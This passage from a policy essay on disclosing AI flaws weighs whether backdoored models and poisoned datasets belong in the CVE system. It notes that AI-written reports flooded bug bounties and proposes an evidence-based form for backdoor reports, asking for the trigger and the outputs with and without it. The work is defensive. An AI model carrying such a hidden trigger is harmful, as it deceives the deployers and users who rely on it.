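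None of these laws clearly requires anyone to report a backdoor that a researcher finds before an attacker uses it. A warning would do the most good at that stage, but it depends entirely on voluntary disclosure. However, extending the reporting duty to unexploited backdoors might make suppliers look less hard for them, and an authority that received every suspicion would struggle to tell which were real.

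### One reporting system or several

Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* (2026) argues for extending the CVE Program to AI threats. It describes backdoored models and poisoned datasets as outside the programme's historical scope, and argues that using existing infrastructure is the fastest way to get new standards adopted. For models, the gap is narrower than the paper suggests, since the CVE rules already allow for products that somebody has modified to be malicious. But the practical argument is sound, because a warning on the CVE list reaches more deployers than one in a new database.

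The danger is that complaints about model behaviour would follow. People can produce jailbreaks and wrong answers far faster than anyone can assess them, as the DEF CON panel discovered on its first day. Software projects have already had similar trouble with reports written by AI. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the developers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, permanently closed their bug bounty after such reports pushed the share of submissions confirmed as real flaws below 5%. In March 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, which covers open-source software, for much the same reason.

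A CNA that accepted every flaw report would face both problems, and would have to check a statistical argument in each report. Its delays would also affect people waiting for records of ordinary software flaws. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* recognises that reviewing AI incidents could take a lot of work, and proposes a separate governing body for it, modelled on the CNAs.

A shared reporting form makes more sense than a shared list. A reporter could fill in one form, as with FLARE-AI, and the recipients could decide what kind of record to create. A reproducible backdoor that runs an attacker's commands would get a CVE number. A model that gives rude answers in Portuguese would go on a flaw list, and an injury would go in an incident database. Records with the same cause would be linked. The CVE list would stay useful for patching, and reporters wouldn't need to learn each recipient's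 definitions first.

A shared form also makes bad reports easier to send. If eight organisations each spend an hour on the same worthless report, they lose eight hours instead of one. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering reports by the sender's track record, as commercial bug-bounty platforms do. But that disadvantages newcomers and is hard to combine with anonymity, which a worried employee of a supplier might need.

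For backdoors, recipients could filter reports by evidence instead. A form could ask for the model file's checksum, the suspected trigger, and the model's outputs for the same prompts with and without the trigger. An anonymous reporter could provide all of these, and the supplier could rerun the test automatically before anyone read the report.
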